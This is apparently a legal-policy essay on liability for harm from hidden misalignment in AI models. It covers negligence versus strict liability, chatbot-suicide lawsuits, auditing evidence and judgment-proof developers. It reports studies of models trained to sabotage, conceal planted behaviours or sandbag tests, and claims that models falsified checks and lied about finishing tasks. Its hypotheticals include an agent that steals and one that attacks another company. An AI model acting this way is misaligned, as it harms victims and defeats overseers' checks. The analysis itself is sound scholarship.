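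This gives a developer that skipped nearly all its testing good reason to worry. It helps a victim less if the developer ran most of the usual tests and left out one audit of doubtful value, because the evidence of carelessness is weak and a judge has little reason to be lenient about causation. Weil's concern is therefore strongest for the extra alignment work that a fairly careful company is considering.

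Strict liability does not solve every causal problem either. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a child with an existing mental illness who dies by suicide after talking to a chatbot. Under any liability rule, someone has to decide whether the chatbot caused the death.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide that April. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from telling his parents. Their *First Amended Complaint* makes seven claims, including negligence, product liability and wrongful death. The case is pending in state court in San Francisco.

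OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. OpenAI said in its answer to the complaint that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It also said that he had told ChatGPT about recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it. Both sides rely on the same chat history. A jury might conclude that the chatbot made his death more likely and still be unsure whether he would have lived without it.

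Even if the jury blames the chatbot for the harm, the Raines' claim about rushed testing also requires proof that more testing would have prevented it. OpenAI says that it tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including on users' mental health, and that the model passed. It could add that more weeks of the same tests would have changed nothing. The Raines could answer that OpenAI's safety staff wanted the time for red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and that this might have found what the standard tests missed.

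Some of their other claims depend less on testing. If they argue that a safer chatbot would have ended conversations about suicide, the jury must decide whether ending those conversations would have saved Adam, but not whether a longer evaluation would have led OpenAI to build such a chatbot. The law journal post *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that the negligence and wrongful death claims in *Raine* and similar cases will probably be decided on causation and depend heavily on the facts.

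Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his delusions. OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss the claim over his death because a state court was already hearing one over his mother's. The judge refused in April 2026, partly because whether ChatGPT caused her death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused his, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

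The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, allege that he had no history of mental illness and that police investigators named his long philosophical conversations with ChatGPT as a contributing factor in his death, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). If they can prove he had no such history, OpenAI will find it harder to blame an earlier illness than in *Raine*. But proof that the conversations contributed to his death would not necessarily show that he would have lived without them.

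### What experts could establish after an incident

Nobody can go back and run an audit that a developer skipped, but experts can test how well similar audits work by planting a flaw in a model and asking auditors to find it.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) describe a test at Anthropic in which they trained three models to sabotage the company and mixed them with two harmless ones. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and did not flag the other two. The auditors used the methods Anthropic applies to its own models before release, so the result does not show what an outsider with less access could find.

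A plaintiff could use this result against a developer that had run no audit, but it has two weaknesses. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing, so these models are poor stand-ins for one with a well-hidden flaw. The sample was also only three models, and an audit that catches half of such saboteurs would still catch all three about one time in eight.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattering users or secretly favoring a country, and trained them not to confess when asked. An automated investigator tried to identify each behavior with different sets of tools. Its success varied greatly with how the models were trained. Models were harder to audit if they had learned their behavior from demonstrations instead of documents describing it, and harder still after more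 thorough training not to confess.

A developer can therefore easily challenge any expert who estimates a success rate from planted flaws. If the expert's auditors find 12 out of 20 planted flaws, the supplier has evidence that an audit had a 60% chance of finding the real one, and may win. But the developer's expert could plant similar flaws by another method, find that auditors catch only 8 out of 20, and argue for 40%. No one knows which method best resembles the way the real flaw arose.

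A plaintiff's expert might be able to do useful work without access to the model's internals. The most effective tools in *AuditBench* used a second model to write many different prompts for the model under investigation, which requires only the ability to send it prompts and read its answers. Tools that look inside a model helped mainly with the easier targets, according to Anthropic's summary. The expert would still need the same version of the model that caused the harm.

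Anthropic also notes that tools that produced accurate evidence on their own often did not help the investigator reach the right answer, because the investigator ignored them or misread the results. An expert who shows that a tool gives a signal when used on the accounting agent has not shown that auditors would have understood that signal before release.

Hindsight causes a similar problem. In an *auditing game*, one team hides a flaw and another looks for it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes one with ten models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests. Several techniques looked promising, but the researchers tried them only after the game, when they knew which models were underperforming. They warn that these results are not strong evidence that the techniques would have worked without that knowledge.

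An expert who investigates the theft also knows what the agent did and where to look. The expert can use that knowledge to show that the model has a tendency to steal, by starting from the theft and rerunning it. But the same knowledge seriously weakens the expert's evidence that an audit before release would have found the tendency. To show that, the supplier would need auditors who know nothing about the theft and who have the tools, time and budget that a reasonable developer would have given them.

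## Negligence or strict liability: which rule rewards unseen care

The timber supplier needs those auditors because it is suing for negligence. Under strict liability it would still have to prove that the developer's model caused the theft, but it could ignore what the developer had or hadn't tested. The choice of rule also affects what a developer does before any harm occurs, especially whether it takes precautions that leave no trace.

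### A test report and a change in training

Shavell points out that negligence liability encourages only the kinds of care that courts examine. A court can find out whether a driver was speeding, but not how often he checked his mirrors. Negligence liability therefore gives him a reason to slow down but little reason to check his mirrors. Under strict liability he pays for the accident whether or not he was careless, so he has a reason to do both.

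In this invented example, a new model has a 5% chance of doing $1 billion of harm because of a hidden flaw, and the developer can buy two precautions for $4 million each. One is a round of standard tests with a published report, which would remove 10% of the risk. The other is replacing certain training tasks that some engineers suspect reward the model for cheating. This would remove 60% of the risk, but nobody would write down the reason for the change, and no outsider would ever know about it.

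Suppose victims can trace the harm and the developer can pay for it. Suppose too that a jury would treat a developer with a report as careful and make a developer without one pay for the whole harm.

| What the developer buys | Price | Expected harm that remains | Developer's total expected cost under negligence | Developer's total expected cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | $50 million | $50 million | $50 million |
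| Report only | $4 million | $45 million | $4 million | $49 million |
| Training change only | $4 million | $20 million | $24 million | $24 million |
| Both | $8 million | $18 million | $8 million | $26 million |

Under negligence, the developer buys the report and doesn't change the training, although changing it would have prevented another $27 million of harm. Under strict liability, the developer changes the training and doesn't buy the report, which would then prevent only $2 million of harm.

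If the victims also had to prove that the report would have prevented the harm, they would fail, because it removes only a tenth of the risk. The developer would then have no reason to buy either precaution.

The gap between the rules narrows if the developer documents the training change and a jury gives it credit for that. Negligence therefore rewards developers for writing down what they do, which is useful, but some care is hard to document, such as an engineer's decision to spend another week on an odd result.

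Juries are also unpredictable. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a jury would find the developer careless despite its report. The training change would then save the developer $5.4 million in expected damages, so the developer would pay the $4 million for it. The break-even chance is about 15%. Uncertainty about verdicts therefore gives companies some reason to take precautions even when no jury will learn of them.

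Strict liability doesn't help with harm that nobody notices or can trace, and it may work worse than negligence when the damages exceed what the developer owns.

### What makes an activity abnormally dangerous

A US court that wanted to apply strict liability to an AI developer without new legislation would probably use the rule on abnormally dangerous activities. Courts often take that rule from the Restatements, the American Law Institute's summaries of judge-made law. Section 520 of the Second Restatement of Torts (1977) lists six factors for a court to weigh together. The table applies them to training a highly capable model, releasing it, and using it internally.

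| Factor | Training | Release to customers | Internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk of harm to people or their property | Low if the model cannot reach outside systems | Depends on the model's abilities | High if a capable agent has few safeguards |
| Any harm is likely to be great | Rarely, during training itself | Possibly, if the model can attack hospitals or power grids | Possibly, for the same reason |
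| Reasonable care cannot remove the risk | Yes, since no known method reliably removes hidden flaws | Largely, since customers keep putting the model in new situations | Less clearly, since the developer controls what the agent can reach |
| The activity is uncommon | Yes, since few companies train such models | Doubtful, since so many people use AI | Yes, for the most capable models |
| The place is unsuitable | Little bearing | Little bearing | Some, if the agent's network connects to the internet |
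| The danger outweighs the value to the community | Disputed, since every later benefit depends on training | Doubtful for ordinary models | Disputed, and outsiders know little about the benefits |

Section 20 of the Third Restatement (2010) reduces the list to two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage.

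Developers' own accounts support the first condition. Ramakrishnan reports that AI companies told METR their models had falsified checks and lied to users about finishing tasks. Weil adds that alignment is an unsolved technical problem, so a developer can follow every known best practice and still release a dangerous model.

A developer that cannot remove a flaw may still be able to stop it from hurting anyone, for example by cutting off an agent's internet access so that it can't break into another company. In *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railroad car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to apply strict liability to the company that had shipped it, largely because careful handling could have prevented the leak, so negligence law could deal with it. OpenAI could make a similar argument about the attack on Hugging Face, since better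 isolation of its agents would probably have prevented it. This argument is much weaker once customers give a flawed model access to their bank accounts.

Whether an activity is common depends on how broadly a court describes it. Using a chatbot is common, but only a handful of companies train the most advanced models. The Third Restatement's commentary treats the distribution of electricity as common because the wires reach most people's homes, even though a single company may own all the wires in a town. A developer could make the same argument about a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, but not about an unreleased agent that only its own staff use. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread to many developers, including some outside the United States, which would make it harder to call their work uncommon.

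Strict liability is also harder to apply to released models, because courts have generally imposed it on people who use dangerous things and not on those who sell them. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), the Oregon Supreme Court required the danger to lie in the activity itself rather than in somebody's improper use of a product. A developer that lets customers download its model resembles a seller of dynamite. One that runs the model on its own servers is more like the person doing the blasting, and one that runs an agent for its own purposes is closer still. The doctrine therefore fits internal deployment, which products liability doesn't cover, better than it fits public release.

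Even if a court accepted all of this, strict liability would cover only the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous. A tiger's owner is strictly liable if it bites a visitor, but not if the visitor trips over its water bowl. If a court called a model abnormally dangerous because it could attack power grids, the man whose health agent played down his stroke symptoms would still have to prove negligence or a defect.

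### The case for strict liability

Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, argues that strict liability suits AI because developers admit that they don't know what their systems can do. That ignorance can help a company in a negligence case, but Henson treats it as part of the danger.

Porcaro (2026), a law professor at Duke University, makes a similar argument about hacking in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, written two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Developers say that their models are rapidly getting better at breaking into computers and that safeguards will always be imperfect. Porcaro concludes that advanced AI, like blasting, creates a risk nobody can fully remove. Strict liability would also spare judges and juries from working out what reasonable care means from cutting-edge research. He would hold both the company hosting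 the model and the person using it liable for the full harm.

Porcaro accepts that he would be stretching the doctrine, which traditionally covers injuries and property damage, not stolen data or lost money. Hugging Face's losses were mostly financial, so his leading example probably falls outside the current rule. A court would have to extend the doctrine to cover both AI and purely financial loss.

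Weil criticizes negligence because courts ask too few questions about a defendant's choices. If he ran somebody over in his SUV, a court would ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. He thinks a court would likewise ask whether an AI developer had run the standard tests, but not whether it should have released a poorly understood system at all.

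Economists call how much somebody drives, or how many jobs a company's agents do, the activity level. Suppose the accounting agent still commits one $80,000 theft per 100,000 jobs after all the testing a court would require. The expected harm is 80 cents per job. Some jobs are worth only 50 cents to the developer and the customer together, so they do more harm than good. Under negligence, the careful developer owes nothing for the thefts, so it takes these jobs. Under strict liability, it would have to charge enough to cover the 80 cents, and customers would stop buying these jobs.

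Hidden flaws make this argument stronger, because the best precaution against a flaw that nobody can find is sometimes to use the model less, or to keep it away from other people's money until research improves. Weil writes that the responsible choice may be not to deploy a model, even after applying the best available techniques.

### Can it be negligent to release a model at all?

Weil takes the argument further in *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms* (2026). By Ramakrishnan's account, Weil claims that some failures will come from emergent behavior, which nobody designed and which current science can neither predict nor prevent. No reasonable precaution would have stopped such a failure, so negligence law would not impose liability for it.

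Ramakrishnan thinks this misdescribes the law, because releasing a model can itself be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court said that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anybody to use. In the English case *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman outside the ground. Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket on a ground where they cannot avoid creating a substantial risk, but the woman lost because balls very rarely left that ground.

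Judges dismiss some claims of this kind, particularly when the activity is one society accepts, such as driving. Ramakrishnan doubts they would do so for a model that steals or encourages a child to kill himself. He found no case in which an AI developer defended itself by saying its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers all said instead that they had taken reasonable precautions.

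He is probably right that a victim could take such a case to a jury, but this does less to encourage unseen care. To judge whether releasing the model was reasonable, the jury has to estimate the risk at the time of release, mostly from the developer's own tests. In the earlier example, the training change cuts the chance of harm from 4.5% to 1.8% for a developer that has also published the report. The jury reads the same report either way, so the change does not improve the developer's defense. The developer gets the full benefit of making the change only under a rule where the quality of its defense doesn't matter, such as strict liability.

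### Benefits the developer cannot charge for

Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability mainly because it makes a developer pay for all the harm from its model, although the developer earns only part of the benefit. Suppose one of the 50-cent accounting jobs also gives 40 cents of benefit to somebody outside the sale, such as a small supplier that gets paid sooner. The job is now worth 90 cents to society and does 80 cents of expected harm, so it should go ahead. A strictly liable developer would still turn it down, because it cannot charge the supplier for that benefit.

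A medical chatbot may suggest a plausible but wrong diagnosis, and the patient may die. If the developer had to pay for every such death, it might not offer diagnoses at all, even if the chatbot saved more patients than it harmed. A developer that had to pay whenever somebody misused information about safe doses of a common medicine would train its model to say very little about medicines. Ramakrishnan also expects developers to avoid some markets. Selling chatbots to the public, some of whom have mental health problems, carries more legal risk than selling equally profitable services to businesses.

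Weil replies that if the benefits of AI outweigh its risks, developers and their customers should be willing to cover the expected damages through higher prices. Strict liability would slow AI down only where the expected harm came close to the benefit, and he thinks society should want caution there. This is a good answer for benefits that customers receive, because they can pay for them, but it fails for benefits to everybody else.

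In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018), Shavell argues that strict liability should control how much of an activity people undertake and that the government should subsidize activities that benefit outsiders. Weil has also proposed grants, tax credits and prizes for the kinds of AI development that have such benefits.

Ramakrishnan thinks governments could hardly design such subsidies. A general subsidy would not change a developer's decisions about particular answers. A developer that received $100 million a year for doing useful work would still lose money on any answer about medicine doses whose expected liability exceeded its revenue. Only a subsidy for that type of answer would change the decision, and a government would need a separate one for every useful thing a model can do. He also thinks legislators are unlikely to enact such a scheme soon.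 If they don't, a court that adopts strict liability now imposes the costs without the subsidy.

How strong this objection is depends on which harms the strict rule covers. Many of Ramakrishnan's examples involve misuse or honest error. In one, a model teaches coding so well that a beginner learns to steal from a crypto wallet, and few people would want the developer to pay. An accounting agent that steals on its own is different, because stopping it takes nothing useful from honest customers unless the fix also makes the agent worse at accounting. Ramakrishnan accepts that a carefully drawn strict liability rule for clear malfunctions would largely avoid his objection. He prefers to treat the malfunction as evidence of negligence, partly because he thinks negligence gives better incentives when the harm could bankrupt the developer.

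If a malfunction only creates a presumption of carelessness, the developer can rebut it with records of good testing, so it gains most from precautions it can prove it took. If the developer must pay for every malfunction, it gains from any precaution that makes malfunctions rarer, even one it can't prove it took. The developer would make the training change under strict liability, but might not under the presumption if its testing records are usually enough to win.

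### Drawing the boundary

Strict liability could also apply only to models with abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to design new pathogens. Ramakrishnan asks how a court would draw the line. One model might be able to attack a power grid by itself, another to find weaknesses in sophisticated software, and a third to find them only in simple software. These abilities differ in degree of risk, and a judge choosing a cutoff would ask the same questions as in a negligence case, with less room to consider the circumstances.

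The classification could also go out of date. If many developers offer models that can attack computers, releasing another one might help defenders more than attackers. Publishing its parameters might also help independent researchers study how such models work, and strict liability would not account for either benefit.

A legislature could avoid the problem by covering only developers of the most advanced models, as California's and New York's safety laws do. That limit is easier to apply, but it would treat a flawed accounting agent from a large developer differently from an identical agent from a small one.

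The wrong definition of a malfunction could even penalize safety work. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, describes how this might happen in products liability. The Third Restatement treats a product as defective if it departs from its intended design. Developers often write safety goals as outcomes, such as "do not crash". Every crash then departs from the design and makes the developer strictly liable, however carefully they built the system. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" on safety measures.

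Suppose two developers sell similar accounting agents, and only one adds a filter meant to block all unauthorized payments. The filter stops nine thefts out of ten. Under the rule that Geistfeld describes, the developer with the filter pays for the tenth theft because the filter failed to do what its developer intended. The other developer might pay for none of its ten thefts because it has no filter that could fail. If both developers had to pay for every theft their agents committed, the one with the filter would pay a tenth as much as the other, so adding the filter would no longer increase its liability.

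### Different rules for different harms

Abraham and Sharkey observe that over several centuries tort law has moved from many special rules toward one general standard of care, and they think AI calls for a return to more varied rules. Depending on the use and the harm, negligence, products liability, strict liability or a new statute might apply. They leave open whether courts can manage several rules for what looks like a single technology.

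Enterprise liability makes a business pay for the harm its activity causes, regardless of fault. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue (2026) decides where it should apply by asking what kind of risk remains after reasonable precautions, who can reduce it, and who can insure it. He rejects enterprise liability for AI financial advisers because the remaining risk is that markets will fall. A developer cannot prevent a crash, which hits all its customers at once.

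The same test gives a different result for a hidden tendency to steal. The remaining risk comes from how the developer trained the model, and nobody is better placed to reduce it. That favors strict liability, at least for thefts small enough to insure. The health agent that plays down symptoms is harder to classify. Some patients would have strokes whoever advised them, so a developer that had to pay for every missed stroke would be paying partly for the ordinary limits of medicine. A court could instead hold the developer liable only for the extra cases caused by the agent's bias, but that would require the same statistics as a negligence claim.

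Henderson rejects across-the-board strict liability, and the debate seems to be moving toward his position. Even supporters of strict liability mostly want it for a limited group of systems or harms. The dispute is over which ones, and the case for including hidden misalignment is stronger than most because ordinary tests so often miss it.

### Treating the model as an employee

Vicarious liability also rewards unseen care, because an employer pays for its employees' wrongs at work even if it hired and supervised them carefully. If the same rule applied to AI models, the timber supplier could recover from the developer without having to fault its tests, and the developer would gain from any change in training that made theft rarer.

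The analogy to an employer's liability is difficult because an employer is liable for a tort the employee committed, and a model cannot commit one, since it is not a legal person and owes nobody a duty. Supporters of the analogy would therefore ask whether the model's conduct would have been a tort if a person had done it. This works fairly well for theft or fraud. Ayres and Balkin (2024) describe AI systems as risky agents without intentions, but Ramakrishnan thinks that an agent pursuing a goal has an intention in the sense the law requires, whether or not it is conscious.

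It is much harder to say when a model has been negligent. A court could compare its error rate with that of human professionals. The health agent, which made 70 hospital referrals to the nurses' 85, would fail this comparison. But if most nurses started following the same model's advice, their average would fall toward 70 and the model would no longer count as negligent, although patients would be no safer. Ramakrishnan adds that some AI agents have no human counterpart. For example, nobody knows how often a reasonable person running all of a house's appliances would accidentally burn it down, so a court could not make the comparison for an agent that does this.

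An employer is usually liable only for what an employee does within the scope of the job. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, an agent sent to buy party supplies online defrauds somebody in an unrelated conversation, and a court would have to stretch the doctrine to hold anyone liable. This limit is a serious weakness in cases of hidden misalignment, because the claim against a model's "employer" gets weaker the further the model's goal is from what anybody asked for. The accounting agent stole to finish its user's accounts, which is arguably within the job. A model that stole to serve a hidden goal of its own, such as acquiring computing power for itself, would be acting outside the job.

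It is also unclear who the employer is. The furniture maker seems more like the employer than the developer does, because it gave the accounting agent its instructions. But the furniture maker can't retrain the model and couldn't have known about the flaw. If the furniture maker were liable, the developer would be pushed to make safer models only by customers who demanded them, and customers can't tell which models are safer. A developer that publishes its model's parameters has an even stronger argument that it isn't the employer.

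Vicarious liability could also favor one kind of precaution over another. Ramakrishnan describes a developer that can either train its model to refuse suspicious requests for hacking help or check users' identities before giving them access. If liability depends on whether the model behaved reasonably, the developer has a reason to choose training even when identity checks would prevent more harm. He concludes that courts should ask whether the developer acted reasonably. That avoids the distortion but brings back the problem of unseen care.

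### Bills before Congress

Two federal bills would change the rules without clearly settling this question. The AI LEAD Act (S. 2937), introduced in the Senate in 2025, builds on products liability. *Law Proofing the Future* explains that courts have moved products liability away from strict liability and toward negligence for claims about design and warnings. Only manufacturing defects still carry strict liability, and hidden misalignment is not a manufacturing defect. If courts interpreted the act the same way, the developer would still have to defend its design choices, and the undocumented training change would do little to help its defense.

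The AI Agent Accountability Act, a Senate bill announced on October 1, 2026, addresses the narrower problem that anti-hacking law requires intent. Its effect on unseen care would depend on what replaced that requirement. A company liable for any break-in by its agents would gain from every improvement in their training, while a company liable only for careless supervision would gain mainly from the supervision it could document. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on January 3, 2027.

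A clearer proposal for strict liability comes from outside Congress. The Future of Life Institute's *strict liability model bill one pager* (2026) summarizes a bill that the institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, drafted for legislators to adopt. The bill would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable, while leaving negligence and products liability claims in place. Victims could sue individually or as a class, and developers could not make them waive that right by contract or force them into private arbitration. Developers also could not use contracts to pass the cost on to others, for example by requiring customers to reimburse them.

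The model bill would give victims six years from the discovery of the injury to sue. This matters for hidden flaws because a company might not notice for years that its purchasing agent had been favoring one supplier. If the six years ran from the purchase instead, the developer could escape liability because the flaw had stayed hidden long enough.

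## Developers that could not pay

Having six years to sue does little to help victims if the developer has no money left when a court rules. A shortage of money can also weaken a developer's incentive to prevent harm, because a company cannot lose more than it has.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out what follows from this. An injurer is judgment-proof if it cannot pay all the damages it owes. A person with $30,000 who does $100,000 of harm loses $30,000. He would lose the same by doing $30,000 of harm, so he has no extra reason to avoid the larger accident. Companies face the same limit. Let W be a developer's assets, and keep the symbols from the earlier model: x for spending on alignment, p(x) for the chance of harm and H for its size. Under strict liability, the developer minimizes

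x + p(x) · min(H, W)

where min(H, W) is the smaller of the two. As long as the harm is below W, a larger harm gives the developer a reason to spend more on care. Above W, the size of the harm no longer matters. The developer spends the same on preventing a harm of twice W as on preventing a harm of a hundred times W.

Judgment-proof companies may also take on activities they should avoid. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because the utility can lose only $100 million.

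### A $200 billion harm and a $5 billion company

Ramakrishnan gives an example in which a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion of damage. The risk is 2% without a safety program, 1% with a basic program costing $10 million, 0.5% with an advanced program costing $50 million, and 0.1% with a comprehensive program costing $200 million. The table shows the value of each upgrade under strict liability.

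| Step | Added cost | Cut in risk (percentage points) | Worth to the developer | Worth to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to basic | $10 million | 1 | $50 million | $2 billion |
| Basic to advanced | $40 million | 0.5 | $25 million | $1 billion |
| Advanced to comprehensive | $150 million | 0.4 | $20 million | $800 million |

Society should want all three steps, but the developer takes only the first, which leaves the risk ten times higher than with the comprehensive program. The figures are for a case in which victims are certain to trace the harm and win in court. If they might fail to do either, each step is worth even less to the developer.

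The developer may also release a model that it should hold back. Suppose a release would bring in $500 million before safety costs and benefit nobody else. With the comprehensive program, which costs $200 million and leaves $200 million in expected harm, the release makes society $100 million better off. With the basic program, it makes society about $1.5 billion worse off. The developer releases the model with the basic program anyway, because it expects to pay only $60 million for the program and damages combined.

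A developer may gain nothing from a precaution that makes a disaster smaller if it could not pay for even the smaller disaster. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a company with less than $1 trillion can release a model in a way that carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability the company would lose everything in either disaster, so it chooses the more profitable release. This weakens the incentive to guard against hidden misalignment, because some of the best safeguards limit how much damage a flawed agent can do, for example by keeping it off the networks that hospitals use.

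### Whether negligence does better

Ramakrishnan uses these examples to defend negligence. Under that rule, a company could win its case, and so survive, because it took an extra precaution. He argues that, with so much at stake, even a modest increase in the chance of winning would be a significant incentive to take precautions. A company's chief lawyer could also tell executives that good safety practice offers some protection against bankruptcy, which would not be true under strict liability.

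Shavell's model partly supports Ramakrishnan. Companies whose assets fall somewhat short of the harm they could cause take proper care under negligence but too little under strict liability. If a company has few enough assets, though, risking them is cheaper than taking proper care, so negligence fails too. The developer in Ramakrishnan's example could have that few assets.

A court applying the Hand formula would find a developer negligent for skipping the comprehensive program, because the last $150 million spent on it prevents $800 million of expected harm. The next table gives the developer's total expected cost, in millions of dollars, if the court requires that program and if it accepts the advanced one, assuming the jury knows exactly which program the developer ran.

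| Program | Strict liability | Negligence, if the advanced program is enough | Negligence, if the court requires the comprehensive program |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Basic | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Advanced | 75 | 50 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 205 | 200 | 200 |

The developer picks the program with the lowest figure in each column. If the advanced program is enough to avoid negligence, the negligence rule leads to more care than strict liability, because the developer buys that program and halves the risk. If the court requires the comprehensive program, the developer takes less care and stays with the basic one, because being certain to avoid liability isn't worth $200 million to a company with a 1% chance of losing $5 billion.

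The developer would need more than $30 billion in assets to choose the comprehensive program under negligence, and more than $37.5 billion under strict liability. In this example, the developer's wealth matters more than the choice of liability rule.

A modest increase in the chance of acquittal is also worth little to a company this size. If the developer has the basic program, raising that chance by ten percentage points saves it $5 million on average. That might pay for better records, but not for a $40 million program. Ramakrishnan expects only a small chance of acquittal after a catastrophic malfunction if courts adopt his malfunction doctrine.

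His argument also assumes that the jury can see how much care the developer took. Suppose the extra $40 million for the advanced program pays for changes in training that nobody records. The jury sees a basic program whether or not the developer makes the changes. If it considers the basic program careless, the developer compares $75 million with the changes to $60 million without them, as under strict liability, and doesn't make them. If it considers the basic program good enough, the developer can avoid liability by spending $10 million and has no reason to spend $50 million. A poor developer therefore has little reason under either rule to take an expensive precaution that the jury can't see.

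Shavell treats care as effort, which doesn't use up the company's money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that when care costs money, the ranking of the two rules can reverse, with strict liability producing more care than negligence. This happens because a company facing bankruptcy partly pays for safety with money that its victims would otherwise have received. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that this effect matters less when harm is unlikely. Here, the $200 million for the comprehensive program would come out of the victims' money only if the harm occurred, which has a 0.1% chance, so the developer saves just $200,000 on average this way.

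### After a first disaster

Liability can make a developer more reckless after it has caused a disaster. The developer may expect to owe more in damages than it has, but the court may not rule for years. Until then, the developer has a reason to take risks that might earn enough to pay them and stay in business. Ramakrishnan calls this "gambling for resurrection".

In an invented example, a developer has $5 billion and expects to owe $20 billion in four years. If it works carefully, it will earn another $3 billion, and all $8 billion will go to the victims. If it rushes out a much more powerful model, it has a 20% chance of earning $30 billion and an 80% chance of earning nothing. The new model also has a 2% chance of causing $200 billion in harm.

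Working carefully leaves the owners with nothing, while rushing gives them about a 20% chance of keeping $15 billion. The risk of another disaster hardly affects their choice, because they will probably lose everything anyway. But rushing is worse for society. It brings in $6 billion on average and causes $4 billion of expected harm, for an expected net gain of $2 billion, compared with a certain gain of $3 billion from working carefully.

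Ramakrishnan thinks a negligence rule would reduce this temptation. The developer would be less likely to owe the first $20 billion, and a jury might hold its later recklessness against it. The second effect is weak if the developer skips alignment work that the jury would never hear about. Investors and customers might also abandon the company before it could gamble. Ramakrishnan's concern is greatest for companies racing to build superhuman AI, because a developer in financial trouble might respond by racing faster.

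### What the largest developers can pay

The largest developers now have far more than $5 billion. In 2025 Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thought Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could almost certainly pay a $20 billion liability, because each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars. He expected a liability of that size to bankrupt many start-ups, although OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to raise the money from investors.

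Anthropic's position has changed greatly since then. It filed a *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26 to sell shares to the public. According to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*, the company held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June. With $131.7 billion to lose, a developer would pay for all three steps in Ramakrishnan's example even under strict liability. The last step would cost $150 million and be worth $527 million to the developer.

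The problem returns if the harm is larger and the precaution more expensive. Suppose delaying a release would cost $2 billion in profit and cut the risk of a $1 trillion harm by 0.4 percentage points. The delay would save society an expected $4 billion, but it would still save a developer with $131.7 billion only $527 million, so the developer would not wait.

A developer may also have spent its cash by the time of a judgment. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI* (2026) cites a New York Times tally of Anthropic's agreements for computing power, chips and data centers, which are worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade. Some of the agreements are conditional, and the company may spend less.

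If a developer with such agreements went bankrupt, its suppliers would claim money alongside the victims. Suppose it had $130 billion left and owed $200 billion each to victims and suppliers. If both groups ranked equally, the victims would receive $65 billion, or 32.5 cents per dollar lost. Lenders with a claim on particular assets, such as a data center, would usually be paid from those assets first.

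### Why a valuation is not a compensation fund

Mint reports that people familiar with the matter expect investors to value Anthropic at between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion. Victims could not collect that sum, because a valuation is the share price multiplied by the number of shares, and it depends on the profits that investors expect. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that some investors cut their estimate from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after the company disclosed some financial details. A disaster could reduce the valuation much more. The company could then raise money by selling new shares only if buyers believed that it was still worth more than it owed.

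In a bankruptcy, the victims might receive shares in the reorganized company instead of cash, which would give them a claim on any future profits.

A high valuation can still make a developer more careful. Trout criticizes the standard model for counting a company's current assets but not the future profits its owners would lose. Suppose investors would value the developer at more than $200 billion even after a $200 billion disaster, before subtracting the damages. The owners would then bear the whole harm, and the last safety step would be worth as much to them as to society, $800 million. On this view, the cash figure understates how careful liability can make a successful developer.

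Trout concludes that limited assets are probably not the industry's main problem, and that competition for market share may matter at least as much. He guesses that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI wouldn't act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of a major accident.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes similar competitive pressure. In his reading of the prospectus, Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. A company that believes this has less to gain from caution, because slowing down could also cost it future profits.

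### Subsidiaries and small companies

A rich parent company may not have to pay for harm its subsidiary causes. The law generally treats a corporation's debts as its own, and its owners can lose only what they invested. A court can "pierce the corporate veil" and make the owners pay, but this is an exception.

A parent with $400 billion could therefore put its riskiest agents in a subsidiary with $5 billion, which would then have the weak incentives in Ramakrishnan's example. This works less well if the parent trained the model itself, because victims could sue the parent for its own careless training or testing without piercing the corporate veil.

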